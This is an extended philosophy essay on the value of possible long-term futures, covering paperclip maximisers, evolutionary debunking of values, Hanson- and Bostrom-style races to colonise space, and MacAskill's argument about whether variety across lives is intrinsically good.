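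The example futures give similarly mixed results, because the two theories of welfare lead to very different futures, but neither future is close to worthless by the other theory. A hedonist with control of every star would create the uniform bliss future. By the four-good list from the section on goods besides welfare, that future is worth about 31% as much as the varied future. To a hedonist, the varied future is worth 80% as much as uniform bliss.

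If small differences in values were enough to make a future nearly worthless, many humans would be as bad as paperclip maximisers by each other's standards. Yudkowsky thinks a future without boredom or contact with reality would lose nearly all its value, but Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with endless repetition or life in an experience machine. Classical utilitarians might split into groups with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, and each group would think the others were wasting the galaxies. Taken to its limit, this reasoning implies that we could each trust only our present selves, since a book or a love affair might change us slightly tomorrow. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion and expects that many people would create futures far better than paperclips. But anyone who defines triviality by distance from "our" values still needs to explain why "our" refers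 to eight billion people rather than one.

### Where small differences do little harm

Value is not fragile for an agent whose goal is easy to satisfy. An agent that wants at least one paperclip would be fully satisfied with a universe full of them, but a paperclip maximiser would consider a universe with only one almost worthless. So the future we would choose can be much better by another being's standards than the future it would choose is by ours.

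It can also fail when an agent cares, even slightly, about how things go by other people's standards. How much this helps depends on what those people want. Common-sense utopia needs only about 10^−21 of the reachable resources, so a paperclip maximiser with a tiny amount of kindness could provide all of it and turn everything else into paperclips. Someone who wanted only common-sense utopia would lose nothing. But on the total view, giving us 1% of the stars would achieve only 1% of the value, and the future would still be a disaster compared with the best one.

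Views that focus on avoiding suffering are another exception. A universe of paperclips contains no suffering, and neither does a universe of staples or bare rock. People who care only about preventing suffering would be content with almost any future that didn't produce it, and would consider the mindless paperclip future as good as the varied future could ever be. This exception depends on most goals leading to futures without suffering, which might not be true if pursuing them required workers who could feel pain.

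A goal can be trivial even if pursuing it produces varied results. The paperclip example can obscure this because paperclips are all alike, which makes repetition look like the problem. The digits of pi never settle into a repeating pattern, but a civilisation that covered every planet with them would still seem to have achieved very little. Ever-changing static would be no better. A universe that several maximisers divided into regions of paperclips, staples and thumbtacks would be more varied than one of paperclips alone, but hardly more worthwhile.

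A reader of one of Carlsmith's essays objected that paperclips are a loaded example, because they were chosen to look like the opposite of art. Real alien values might resemble an unfamiliar kind of music, which we could admire without understanding. That is possible, but the pi example suggests that novelty alone wouldn't make such music valuable. It would also need listeners, or some beauty we could recognise.

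### Is a total utilitarian a kind of paperclip maximiser?

Carlsmith notes in *Being nicer than Clippy* that many people have observed that a paperclip maximiser looks a lot like a total utilitarian. Both want to tile the universe with one highly optimised pattern. The utilitarian's pattern is *hedonium*, matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible. Human bodies are inefficient at this, so a sufficiently powerful utilitarian would, at least in theory, have a reason to turn our atoms into hedonium.

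The resemblance between maximizing bliss and maximizing paperclips is a weak objection to the total view's ranking. Two people can both want as much as possible of one thing, and it still matters whether that thing is rescued children or bottle tops. The total view ranks uniform bliss far above the mindless paperclip future because each blissful life is good for the being who lives it, while a paperclip in a lifeless universe is good for nobody. People who find copies of one life pointless are objecting to sameness, which is a separate complaint.

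The danger to existing people is more troubling, but someone can rank the uniform bliss future first and still think it wrong to kill anyone to bring it about. Carlsmith argues that we differ from a paperclip maximiser partly because of this kind of restraint, or "niceness", which includes giving some weight to what others want just because they want it.

To separate restraint from value, Carlsmith imagines a group of law-abiding, friendly humans who spend their own money on making paperclips. By ordinary liberal standards, this is no more anyone else's business than stamp collecting. The group then grows rich and numerous by fair means, until it controls most of the future's resources. It respects everyone's rights and leaves others plenty of room for whatever they enjoy, but it turns nearly all the galaxies into paperclips.

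Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but a very different kind of bad outcome from somebody killing everyone and taking their property. If that is right, people can pursue a trivial objective without doing anything wrong, and calling their objective trivial doesn't by itself give anyone permission to stop them.

The comparison is more uncomfortable for utilitarians who are also subjectivists, because they have to admit that a reflective paperclip maximiser could dismiss pleasure with as much justification as they dismiss paperclips. But a subjectivist who values friendship, knowledge and wild nature has to admit the same about those goods, so the comparison gives us no reason to prefer a longer list of goods to a single one.

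### Does evolution undermine our standard?

The paperclip maximiser's goal looks arbitrary partly because we can imagine how it arose, perhaps from a careless instruction. Our own values have a history too. Street argues that natural selection shaped them heavily, if indirectly, by favouring animals that felt drawn to protect their young and repay help. Those tendencies later influenced our considered judgements. If we had evolved more like social insects, we might value our own survival only when it helped the colony.

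Street argues that realists can't explain how the evolutionary history of our values relates to independent truths about value. If there is no relation, evolution shaped our values without regard to those truths, and we could have arrived at them only by luck. Reflection can't fix this, she argues, because we can only test our value judgements against other value judgements that evolution shaped in the same way.

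Realists may reply that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp the truth about value. That is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks a simpler one is better. Parents who value their children protect them, which spreads the parents' genes whether or not children really are valuable.

If this is right, a realist has much less justification for calling paperclips trivial, though it doesn't follow that paperclips are valuable. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, compare such arguments to discovering that a pill made you believe baobab trees are native to Australia. You would no longer have good reason to hold the belief, though it could still be true. A paperclip maximiser that learned where its goal came from would be in the same position. Street's own response is to give up realism, in which case joy and paperclips still differ in value, but only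 from our standpoint.

Realists have defended both of the options that Street rejects. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the idea that our moral attitudes track moral facts all fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, considers whether pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If so, evolution has led us towards many true judgements without our ancestors having to detect value, because it made us enjoy much of what we seek. If not, most of our values are mistaken, and realists should accept that. Skarsaune concludes that evolution poses no new problem for realists in either case. But the argument offers no evidence that joy matters more than paperclips, because its first case assumes that pleasure is good.

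Street argues that even the badness of pain depends on our attitudes. A drug might make a patient enjoy the sensation of a broken leg. If the sensation is still pain, it no longer seems to give the patient any reason to stop it. If it is no longer pain, then disliking a sensation is part of what makes it pain, so its badness still depends on an attitude. Realists can reply that they only ever claimed independence from our beliefs and judgements, not from raw likes and dislikes. This weaker realism still distinguishes the two paperclip futures, because the conscious workers in one like how they feel and the mindless machinery in the other likes nothing.

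Debunking arguments can also undermine some values but not others. Dale and Saad cite Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer's argument that evolutionary explanations undermine egoism but not impartial concern for everyone. If that is correct, debunking would widen the gap in value between joy and mindless paperclips, because fewer alternatives to impartial concern would remain credible. It would also weaken any preference for a human future over an equally happy non-human one.

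Debunking arguments can also trouble subjectivists. Dale and Saad point out that someone's ideally informed self might drop a value on learning how it evolved. Suppose our dislike of monotony exists only because it led our ancestors to look for new sources of food. If we would give it up after learning this, the uniform bliss future would look much better by our own idealised standards. The mindless paperclip future wouldn't look any better, because losing a reason to value variety doesn't give us a reason to value paperclips. At worst, debunking would leave us with no reason to value anything, and the varied future would then be worth no more to us than the paperclips.

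## What is a future worth if whatever spreads fastest decides its content?

In some possible futures, nobody's goal decides what the galaxies contain, not even a goal like a paperclip maximiser's. Many groups compete for resources, the fastest-growing ones end up with nearly everything, and the future contains whatever helped them grow. Joy and friendship survive only if they help a group grow at least as much as they slow it down.

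### Bostrom's two scenarios

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways that selection for whatever spreads fastest could lead to a bad future, even as intelligence and technology keep advancing. In both, people can run their minds as software and copy them.

In the first scenario, competition removes consciousness. Firms sell standard modules for particular mental tasks, and minds that buy arithmetic or planning from specialists outcompete minds that do everything themselves. Eventually, the economy consists of modules trading with one another, and perhaps none is organised in a way that produces experience. In the second scenario, workers stay conscious but stop enjoying themselves. Play, art and humour may have evolved partly as ways to show off abilities, and if easier ways to prove ability become available, the most productive life could be endless dull work.

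Bostrom contrasts agents who spend some of their resources on things they value for their own sake with agents who only maximise fitness, meaning their own growth and reproduction. In a simple model, both groups start with one star's resources and grow exponentially, but the spenders spend a tenth of their income on enjoyment and so grow a tenth more slowly. By the time the fitness-maximisers have 10^22 stars' worth, the spenders have 10^19.8, which is less than 1% of the total. If they spent only a hundredth of their income, they would end up with about 38%.

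A group that restrains itself while others don't falls behind. Bostrom therefore argues that, under certain conditions, only global coordination could prevent the loss of value. This would require a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, such as a world government. A singleton could tax or ban pure fitness-maximisers and subsidise everyone else, so that worthwhile ways of life were also competitive.

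### Hanson's race to the frontier

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) applies economic theory to a race to colonize the stars. Colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up industry there and launch "seeds" towards other oases. Hanson assumes that nothing travels faster than light, that technology has stopped improving, and that whoever reaches an unclaimed star first gets it, because nobody can enforce property rights there. He also assumes that colonists vary in their values and act independently, and that the race has lasted long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

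Let R be the resources a colony has available for seeds at launch, C the cost of one seed, and A the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. The average number of surviving seeds per colony is then

G = R / (C × A)

At the very front, G equals 1, meaning that each colony founds one new colony on average, however many seeds it launches. If G were 2, colonists could launch earlier or aim further, lose more seeds and still replace themselves. Those who did would pull ahead, so the colonists at the front are those who have already pushed G down to 1.

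Colonists in this position will spend almost any amount of resources to gain an advantage. Suppose seeds fail at a constant rate per light year, and a colony must launch a trillion for one to arrive. Halving the failure rate reduces the number needed to a million, so it is worth spending up to a million times as many resources on each tougher seed.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists use up whatever supports fast growth and ignore resources that take longer to exploit, such as most of a star's light. Those who fall behind hurry to catch up and don't stay to build lasting civilisations. But Hanson admits that he can conclude little from the model about slower waves of colonists with other preferences, who might use what the first wave left.

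Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, gives a less bleak picture of the regions behind the front. If colonists occasionally leave behind a few people who want to stay, those people can develop the star and resettle its neighbours. Leaving them behind diverts very few resources from the race, so selection works against it only weakly. Hanson also expects defence to take far fewer resources than conquest across interstellar distances, so the first settlers could keep their stars indefinitely. The content of most settled space would then depend on the tastes of whoever stayed, which might be almost arbitrary.

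### Expanding first and spending later

People who care about value could deliberately race as hard as anyone until no unclaimed galaxies remained within reach, and only then use their resources to create good lives. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, discusses the general idea, which Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage, because they can copy whatever their rivals do.

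Carrying good values would barely slow a probe. It already needs star maps and designs for whole industries, so instructions to create good lives on arrival might increase its data by only a billionth, and the data would be a small part of its mass. If the extra load slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years. Error-correcting codes could protect the instructions from the kind of random changes that alter genes.

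Patience also resolves part of Bostrom's worry about consciousness. Carlsmith distinguishes labour from the values that direct it and from the things valued. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, for example, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. Similarly, unconscious probes could do all the work of expansion for the benefit of conscious beings who come later.

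The speed penalty really does have to be tiny, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose two groups start about ten light years apart and each heads into half of the sky, but one is faster by a fraction *s*. Along their border, the faster group can keep level with the slower one and use its spare speed to move sideways. By the time the front has moved from distance *r*₀ to distance *r*, the border has shifted by an angle (in radians) of about

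θ = √(2*s*) × ln(*r*/*r*₀)

The table uses 10 light years for *r*₀ and 10 billion light years for *r*, and does not account for the expansion of space or the uneven spacing of stars.

| Speed penalty | Shift in the border | Slower group's share of the front |
|---|---|---|
| One in a trillion | 0.002° | 50% |
| One in 100,000 | 5° | 45% |
| One in 1,000 | 53° | 10% |
| One in 100 | more than 90° | 0% |

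With a 1% penalty, the faster group cuts off the slower one about 650,000 light years out, well before either reaches the Andromeda galaxy. Colonists who are even slightly more relaxed than their rivals can therefore be shut out. In an infinite static universe, even a penalty of one in a trillion would eventually let the faster group cut off the slower one. But the accelerating expansion of space puts distant galaxies out of reach, so the race ends before such a small difference matters.

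Matching the fastest rivals would still be a poor bargain if it used up most of the universe. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculates what speed costs. If a civilisation turns a fraction *f* of its available mass into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them, their speed is

*v* = *c* × √(1 − *f*²)

where *c* is the speed of light. With *f* at 10%, the probes travel at 99.5% of the speed of light. Cutting *f* to 1% raises this only to 99.995%, although the table suggests that a difference of half a per cent could decide the race.

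Patient colonists can manage that extra half per cent because they can collect the energy from a small region near home. The solar system alone could launch probes at 87% of the speed of light. For the highest speed Sandberg considers, the harvested region would need a radius only 464 times as large. Dust and radiation would probably keep probes below that speed anyway. Sandberg concludes that even very fast settlement needn't waste a significant share of the reachable resources.

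The disagreement with Hanson is partly about the length of each trip. Hanson assumes short hops, so selection acts over many generations. If probes can fly directly to distant galaxies, there are few generations, and the values of whoever launched them are more likely to survive.

### When patience fails

Patient colonists do best against rivals who also want to use the resources for something. A utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser would both prefer not to burn galaxies for a little extra speed, so they could agree to slow down. Carlsmith is optimistic about such agreements, but not with "locusts", agents that value growing and consuming resources for their own sake. Locusts might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, and they would have no reason to negotiate because they value the burning itself. If burning galaxies did bring a 1% gain in speed, patient colonists would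 have to burn theirs too or be enclosed by the locusts.

As unclaimed galaxies run out, patient colonists can stop burning the ones they hold. How much they keep then depends on the resources they need for defence. Suppose locusts with equal resources use everything to attack them, and repelling an attack takes a fraction *k* of the resources used in it. Defence then takes a fraction *k* of the colonists' resources and leaves 1 − *k* for good lives. They lose 1% if *k* is 0.01 and everything if *k* is 1.

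In a comment on Carlsmith's talk, one reader put the chance that defence has the advantage at about 80%, and estimated that leaving locusts unchecked would therefore lose about 20% of the future's value. The reader also raised the serious counterargument that the most efficient structures in space may be too big to dodge incoming weapons. Sandberg adds that settlers could destroy their resources before an invader got them, which makes invasion pointless for anyone who wants them. That threat wouldn't deter locusts who are happy to see things destroyed.

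The race itself could also waste resources. Sandberg notes that once everyone's probes travel at the highest possible speed, rivals may launch huge numbers of them, each with a small chance of arriving first. Conflict might also push people to use resources early. Sandberg cites an estimate that this could reduce the value achieved by a factor of 10^30, because most of the value comes from using resources in the far future. If so, a patient group that kept every star but had to use them quickly would achieve almost none of what it could have.

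Some good values are also harder to postpone or to combine with ruthless competition. Anyone who thinks a good life must include leisure now can't put it off for ten billion years. People who refuse to lie, or who must protect fragile human bodies, have a handicap that their rivals may not share. Carlsmith suggests that agents who reflect less may do better because they don't stop to ask whether a winning strategy causes suffering.

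Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of constraint on competition, at least to stop locust-like agents from arising or growing powerful. Bostrom's position is similar, but Carlsmith worries more that an authority able to prevent locusts could also impose tyranny or stagnation. There may also be a deadline for imposing such constraint. Hanson argues that a centre can overtake colonists who break the rules while it is still growing and innovating, but not once its growth slows and enough varied colonists are far away and moving fast.

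### How good would the winners' lives be?

If the fastest growers took everything, their lives might still have some value. Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, points out that harsh competition produced human beings. Groups that cooperate can beat individuals who don't, so evolution favoured anger at cheats as well as affection. It also favoured play and curiosity, which helped animals learn. Millidge thinks societies of competing AIs might develop similar values for the same reasons.

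According to Millidge, this requires agents to have roughly equal power, something to gain from working together, and repeated dealings in which they remember who cheated. Their computing power must also be limited, because an agent that could calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit it would have no use for a general rule against it.

Hanson's frontier seems to lack the most important of these conditions, because he expects colonies and seeds at the very front to have little to do with one another, which gives them few chances to build trust. Settled neighbours behind the front would deal with each other for much longer, so cooperation is more plausible there. Even there, as Carlsmith notes, the reasons to be nice to useful partners don't extend to the weak.

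A hedonist would first want to know whether the winners are conscious. Carlsmith thinks it is an open question whether any sufficiently intelligent mind that models itself would be conscious. If every such mind would be, even a world of locusts would contain a great deal of experience, though Carlsmith is less confident that it would contain much pleasure. Hanson says frontier colonists could still find happiness, and that a hard life would seem normal to them, but nothing in the model requires them to be happy.

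On preference-satisfaction theories, the seeds that fail could matter a great deal. If each seed carries a mind that wants to settle a star, and only one seed in a million succeeds, then 999,999 minds fail to get what they want for each one that does. Minds that cared only about their line surviving would do far better. Locusts that want only to consume would get what they want as long as something was left to consume.

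On an objective-list theory, the colonists would have great knowledge, and crossing the universe might count as an achievement. But Hanson assumes that technology has already stopped improving, so they might have little left to discover. They would also have few opportunities for friendship at the front.

Some invented figures show how much the ranking depends on the quality of these lives. Suppose each of the 10^22 reachable stars supports ten billion conscious colonists for a thousand years before its resources run out. That makes 10^33 century-long lives. If each has a welfare of 1, the total view makes this future about ten trillion times as good as common-sense utopia, but only a hundred-millionth as good as uniform bliss. On the average view, it is an eightieth as good as common-sense utopia. On the critical-level view with c = 5, it is worse than the empty future. If the average welfare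 is −1 instead of 1, the total and average views also rank it below the empty future.

If patient colonists hold half the stars and need few resources to defend them, filling those stars with bliss would, on the total view, produce half the value of the uniform bliss future, even if the locusts' half were worth nothing.

Carlsmith says a competitive future might also have the advantage of being less repetitive than a universe of paperclips, with new strategies and ways of life constantly replacing old ones. Millidge gives a biological reason to expect this. When one species becomes very common, others gain by evolving ways to exploit or resist it, so even plankton competing for the same sunlight haven't converged on a single best type. But colonists at the front of Hanson's wave all behave in nearly the same way, because any who try something slower fall behind.

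## Is variety good in itself?

A race to settle space could fill the galaxies with nearly identical colonists without anyone intending it. A civilisation might also choose sameness because it had worked out which life was best and wanted as many beings as possible to live it. Many people feel that such a future would be missing something, even if every life in it were superb. Philosophers disagree about whether it would actually lack anything of value.

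### MacAskill's two worlds

Comparing the uniform bliss future with the varied future doesn't isolate the effect of sameness, because the blissful copies also lack friends and knowledge. In April 2026, MacAskill proposed a cleaner test in Forethought's *The Saturation View*. In a world called Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives, and almost no two are much alike in their bodies, personalities, interests or accomplishments. The best lives are only modestly better than the worst. A second world, Homogeneity, has the same number of people, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety, with the same character and life history.

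MacAskill thinks Variety is better, and bases this on a principle called the Value of Variety: of two equally large worlds full of excellent lives, the one with many different kinds of life is better, other things equal, than the one that repeats a single life. In the actual comparison, however, the copies are slightly better off on average, so anyone who prefers Variety must think variety is worth giving up some welfare.

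### Why standard theories favour the copies

Take a tiny version of Variety with three people: a gardener with welfare 80, a composer with 85 and an explorer with 90. Homogeneity then contains three explorers, each with 90. Almost all prominent theories of population ethics accept two principles that together make the explorers' world better:

- Pareto: if the same people exist in two worlds, and everyone is at least as well off in the first as in the second, and someone is better off, then the first world is better.
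- Anonymity: if two worlds have the same number of people at each welfare level, they are equally good.

The argument has three steps:

1. Start with Variety and raise the gardener and the composer to 90, while they go on gardening and composing. By Pareto, this improves the world.
2. Compare the improved world with Homogeneity. Each has three people at 90, so by Anonymity they are equally good.
3. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

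Suppose a theory gives the value of a world as V = F(*w*₁, *w*₂, …, *w*ₙ), where each *w* is one person's welfare and the order doesn't matter. The improved world and Homogeneity both have the list (90, 90, 90), so they get the same value whatever F is. Philosophers call theories of this form *formal welfarism*. On these theories, it can't matter whether the three people are all explorers or are a gardener, a composer and an explorer. If F also rises whenever somebody's welfare rises, Homogeneity is better than Variety, as it is on all four views in the section on happy lives. A formal welfarist who dislikes this result can at most call the two worlds incomparable.

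People who value variety will reject Anonymity, because the variety disappears in step 2. They can accept Pareto in this example, but not in every case. If all three people lived exactly the same life and each had welfare 91, Pareto implies that this would be an improvement, and people who value variety might disagree. They can still accept weaker versions of both principles that cover only comparisons where the kinds of life stay the same. MacAskill compares this to valuing nature. If wilderness is good in itself, a change that destroys it could make the world worse even though everyone is slightly better off.

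### The monoculture problem

Nobody has yet faced a choice between Variety and Homogeneity alone, because institutions that enforced uniformity also tended to make people worse off. Digital minds could make that choice possible, since designers could search for the mind that gets the most welfare from a given amount of resources and then copy it perfectly.

Suppose a civilisation has resources R. It spends a share *x* on a kind of life that yields *a* units of welfare per unit of resources, and the rest on a kind that yields *b*. Total welfare is

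R × [*ax* + *b*(1 − *x*)]

If *a* is larger than *b*, the total is highest when *x* = 1. So on the total view, it is best to fill the universe with the first kind, even if its advantage is only one part in a billion. MacAskill calls this the *monoculture problem*. On almost every existing theory, the best possible future consists almost entirely of copies of whichever life is most efficient.

In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, one reader asks whether many kinds of life might be equally efficient. If they were exactly tied, supporters of the total view would be indifferent between a future with one kind and a future with all of them. If instead a trillion kinds came within 0.1% of the best, a future containing all of them would lose at most 0.1% of the total value. The total view would still give no reason to accept that small loss for the sake of variety.

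Another reader doubts that the copies would be so well off. The friends of the best-off person in Variety don't exist in Homogeneity, so either the copies are all deceived about their relationships or they know only duplicates of themselves. On an objective-list theory, that could make their lives much worse.

Designers could avoid this by copying a whole community. On the figures for the example futures, all the reachable stars could support 10^21 copies of common-sense utopia. That makes 10^39 people with an average welfare of 80, the same as in the varied future, but with 10,000 kinds of life instead of a trillion. The total view ranks the two futures equally. A commenter on MacAskill's follow-up to *The Saturation View* finds repeated copies of an improved Earth much less troubling than repeated copies of one person, and not obviously worse than a more varied universe. People who share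 this reaction may care mainly about the variety each person can encounter, and that variety could matter only because it improves people's lives.

### Arguments that variety has value of its own

MacAskill asks us to imagine a moment of love or insight so wonderful that anyone alive today would give up years of ordinary happiness to experience it. A second possible moment is very slightly better and uses the same resources, so a civilisation produces the second over and over and never the first. MacAskill feels that this would be a tremendous loss.

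A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *The Saturation View* tried the same case with torture, asking whether it would be better to alternate two tortures, one slightly worse than the other, or to repeat the milder one forever. The reader wants less suffering and doesn't care about the mixture. If variety matters among good experiences but not bad ones, the difference needs an explanation. MacAskill weakly feels that a hell with many different torments would be worse than one with a single torment, which would make the two cases alike, but he admits that this intuition is less clear.

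Most people also seem to want variety in their own lives. Suppose you could live for an extremely long time and have either a wide range of wonderful experiences or your single best moment repeated, and you wouldn't get bored either way. MacAskill expects most of us to choose the range. Philosophers including C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare have suggested comparing outcomes by asking which you would choose if you had to live every life in them. By that test, someone who wants variety within a life has a reason to want it across lives too.

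Memory may explain the preference for a varied life. One LessWrong commenter on *The Saturation View* would choose the best experience every time if they forgot all the earlier times, just as people wish they could forget a film and see it fresh. Somebody who lived every copy's life in turn wouldn't remember the previous ones. Another commenter points out that we judge our own lives as wholes, and that a good life isn't just a collection of good moments. It is less clear that a universe of strangers forms such a whole.

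Even if variety within a life is good in itself, designers could put it inside the life they copy. A reader of Forethought's newsletter imagines a "master of all trades" who experiences friendship, romance, sport, scholarship and art in a single life. A future of such copies would lack only more lopsided lives, such as that of a monk devoted to one kind of painting. The reader suspects that monoculture seems so bad because we picture the repeated life as thin.

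MacAskill's next argument is about first instances. Michelangelo's *David* seems more valuable than any replica, and the first journey to the South Pole seems a greater achievement than the thousandth. If many goods have special value the first time they exist, lives or experiences may too. But a second *David* adds little for visitors who can already see the first, while a second happy person still has their own happiness. The first polar journey was also harder and more dangerous than later ones, which may be why it impresses us. The reader who raised the torture case mentions a polar bear that takes a route no bear has taken before. If the walk feels no different to the bear, being first doesn't seem to matter.

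### The principle of plenitude

The belief that variety makes a world better goes back to Plato's *Timaeus*, according to Lovejoy's *The Great Chain of Being* (1936). In the *Timaeus*, the maker of the world has mortal creatures made because the universe would be incomplete without them. Lovejoy named the idea the *principle of plenitude*. It includes the claims that every possible kind of thing must exist and that "the world is the better, the more things it contains".

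In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas applied the idea to a case much like MacAskill's. He held that an angel is better than a stone, but that two angels are not therefore better than an angel and a stone, because two natures are better than one. In the early eighteenth century, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz argued that a wise creator must vary what it makes. He noted that Midas became poorer when he had nothing but gold, and that no sensible person would own a thousand fine copies of Virgil or eat only partridge. In 1799 the theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher drew on the same tradition when he asked what "the uniform repetition of even the highest ideal" would be, compared with humanity's endless variety.

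This history shows that others have shared MacAskill's intuition, but it is weaker evidence for that intuition than the number of famous names suggests. The later writers inherited the idea from earlier ones, so they didn't all reach it independently. They often used it to explain why a perfect God would create imperfect things. Aquinas held that a universe without evil would be less good than the actual one. Lovejoy recounts that the young Friedrich Schiller welcomed error and madness as additions to the world's completeness. MacAskill's principle is much more modest, since it concerns only excellent lives.

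The historical examples are also less convincing when applied to welfare. Aquinas gives up an angel for a stone, which can't enjoy anything. Leibniz's book collector gains nothing from the extra copies of Virgil, but a thousand readers could each enjoy one.

MacAskill's remaining argument is that the Saturation View, a theory on which variety adds value, can escape several older problems in population ethics. The reader with the polar bear replied that this is a reason to adopt the theory but not independent evidence that variety matters.

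### Could the preference be a mistake?

Variety is useful because people who try different things learn more, and a society with many ways of life is less likely to be ruined by one mistake. Our liking for variety might therefore be a habit we formed where variety nearly always helped, and it might lead us to misjudge imaginary worlds where it doesn't.

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* argues that MacAskill gets the relation between variety and value backwards. Following Wilhelm von Humboldt and John Stuart Mill, it holds that people find out which lives are worth living by trying them, so variety is a condition for discovering value, not an end in itself. The essay also rejects any attempt to rank futures by formula, because no theorist can know today what people will later learn to value.

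That is a good reason to be cautious about choosing a uniform future now. It doesn't show that such a future would be worse, because a complete future already includes whatever its people discovered and how much they benefited. If discovery were the only reason to want variety, a civilisation could experiment for a million years and then copy the best life it had found without losing anything. Cosmos Institute would presumably say that the experiments could never be finished.

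Variety also protects us against being wrong about what is good, but this protection need not raise expected value. Suppose there are two kinds of life, one worth 100 and the other worth nothing, and we have no idea which is which. If everyone lives the same kind, the average life is equally likely to be worth 100 or 0. If half the people live each kind, the average is certain to be 50. The expected value is 50 either way. If one kind has a 60% chance of being the good one, giving everybody that kind raises the expected value to 60, while an even split still yields 50.

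If value grows in proportion to the number of good lives, uncertainty alone gives no reason to hedge. Hedging appeals to people who dislike risk, or who already think that more of the same is worth less. But many people do dislike risk, especially when the whole future is at stake, so hedging may still explain much of the intuition that variety is good.

MacAskill accepts that variety is useful and that we should sometimes hedge, but still finds Homogeneity worse after allowing for both. Critics doubt that people can allow for them properly. Another reader on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that we count variety twice, because the copies' stated welfare already reflects any boredom or loneliness, but we can't help imagining how bored we would be in their place. Nothing in human life resembles a pleasure that never fades, so it is hard to know whether we have succeeded in imagining one.

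### Better for whom?

Some people find the uniform world better even at first sight. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in a comment on MacAskill's proposal, calls this obvious. Choosing Variety over Homogeneity gives somebody a worse life and nobody a better one, so you can't tell the person who loses out that anyone benefits. Thornley cites a remark from Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* that we should ask how good a utopia is to live in rather than how interesting it is to look at.

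MacAskill gives two answers. The first is that a strict ban on changes that benefit nobody would also rule out intrinsic value in nature, art or knowledge, though this will persuade only people who believe in such values. The second is that someone who picks a varied life over endlessly repeating one perfect moment makes some of their days worse than they could have been, but those worse days are no real grounds for complaint, because the life as a whole is richer. MacAskill suggests that we might think of all beings as living one life between them. Thornley's objection would then fail, but so would the ordinary thought that a person who suffers for the sake of a pattern has been wronged.

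*The Reified Referent*, an essay that builds on Thornley's objection, describes two people who live in sealed rooms and will never learn of each other. In the first world, one person has a foot massage and the other has a wonderful meal. In the second, both have the meal. All the experiences are equally good, so neither person has any reason to prefer one world to the other. According to the essay, we can see the first world as better only by imagining an observer who looks into both rooms and enjoys the contrast. Moore's beautiful world without observers raised the same suspicion that we are imagining someone there to enjoy it.

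The essay acknowledges that this reasoning may also count against caring about equality or total welfare. If one person has welfare 2 and another has 10, and neither knows of the other, nobody experiences the inequality, but many people would still prefer that both had 6. Nobody experiences the sum of everyone's welfare either. The essay responds that a sum at least counts only things that somebody feels, while a preference for variety discounts a person's joy because of a relation to other people that nobody feels. One commenter is unpersuaded, and would volunteer for a somewhat worse life so that the universe contained something different, even if no one ever benefited.

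Valuing variety also means giving up separability, since whether a life adds variety depends on which other lives exist. One reader with an identical twin asked whether twins have less moral worth than other people. A LessWrong commenter argued that a wonderful experience today is no less good for the person having it if a clone had the same experience last week. Defenders of variety can agree, and claim only that today's experience adds less to the value of the world.

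### Does an exact copy of an experience add anything?

Someone might dismiss the copies in Homogeneity for a different reason, which is that identical experiences are really just one experience. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, calls this view *Unification*. The opposing view, *Duplication*, is that two brains in exactly the same state have two separate experiences. Bostrom defends Duplication with four arguments:

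- If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would add no pain, so there would be no objection to it on grounds of suffering.
- The universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state almost certainly exists somewhere already. On Unification, nothing we did could then create any new pain or pleasure.
- In such a universe, a few unlucky observers get badly wrong measurements. Our own measurements are still good evidence, because accurate observations are far more common than mistaken ones. If identical experiences counted only once, that difference in frequency would disappear.
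- Your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it entered a state that had never occurred anywhere before, and stop at 10:34, when it entered one that had.

Bostrom found only one explicit defender of Unification, Arnold Zuboff, who imagined surgeons gradually swapping the parts of two identical brains on opposite sides of an operating table. No single step seems to move you across the table, but by the end all your original brain matter is on the other side, so Zuboff concluded that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there can be two streams of experience throughout, whoever "you" are.

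Bostrom also argues that the number of copies needn't be a whole number. If engineers insulated one half of every wire and component in a computer from the other half, each half could run independently, and a single mind could become two. If the insulation were partial or unreliable, the number might be somewhere between one and two. A designer therefore couldn't double the amount of bliss just by making the wires twice as thick.

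Even if Unification were true, it wouldn't support the preference for variety. The uniform bliss future would be worth no more than a single life, but its designers could easily avoid this by giving each copy slightly different surroundings. If 130 background details could each take two forms, such as a red or blue cup, there would be 2^130 combinations, or about 1.4 × 10^39, which is enough to make every life in that future unique. The table shows total welfare on each view, assuming that no two lives in the varied future are exactly alike.

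| Future | Duplication | Unification |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform bliss, exact copies | 10^41 | 100 |
| Uniform bliss, trivial differences | 10^41 | 10^41 |
| Varied | 8 × 10^40 | 8 × 10^40 |

On Unification, the best of the three is a universe of people who differ only in things like the colour of their cups, but people who value variety have larger differences in mind. One LessWrong commenter suspects that the disagreement about repetition is factual, and that a full understanding of consciousness would settle it. That might tell us how many experiences there are, but people who agreed on the number could still disagree about whether a universe of near-copies was impoverished.

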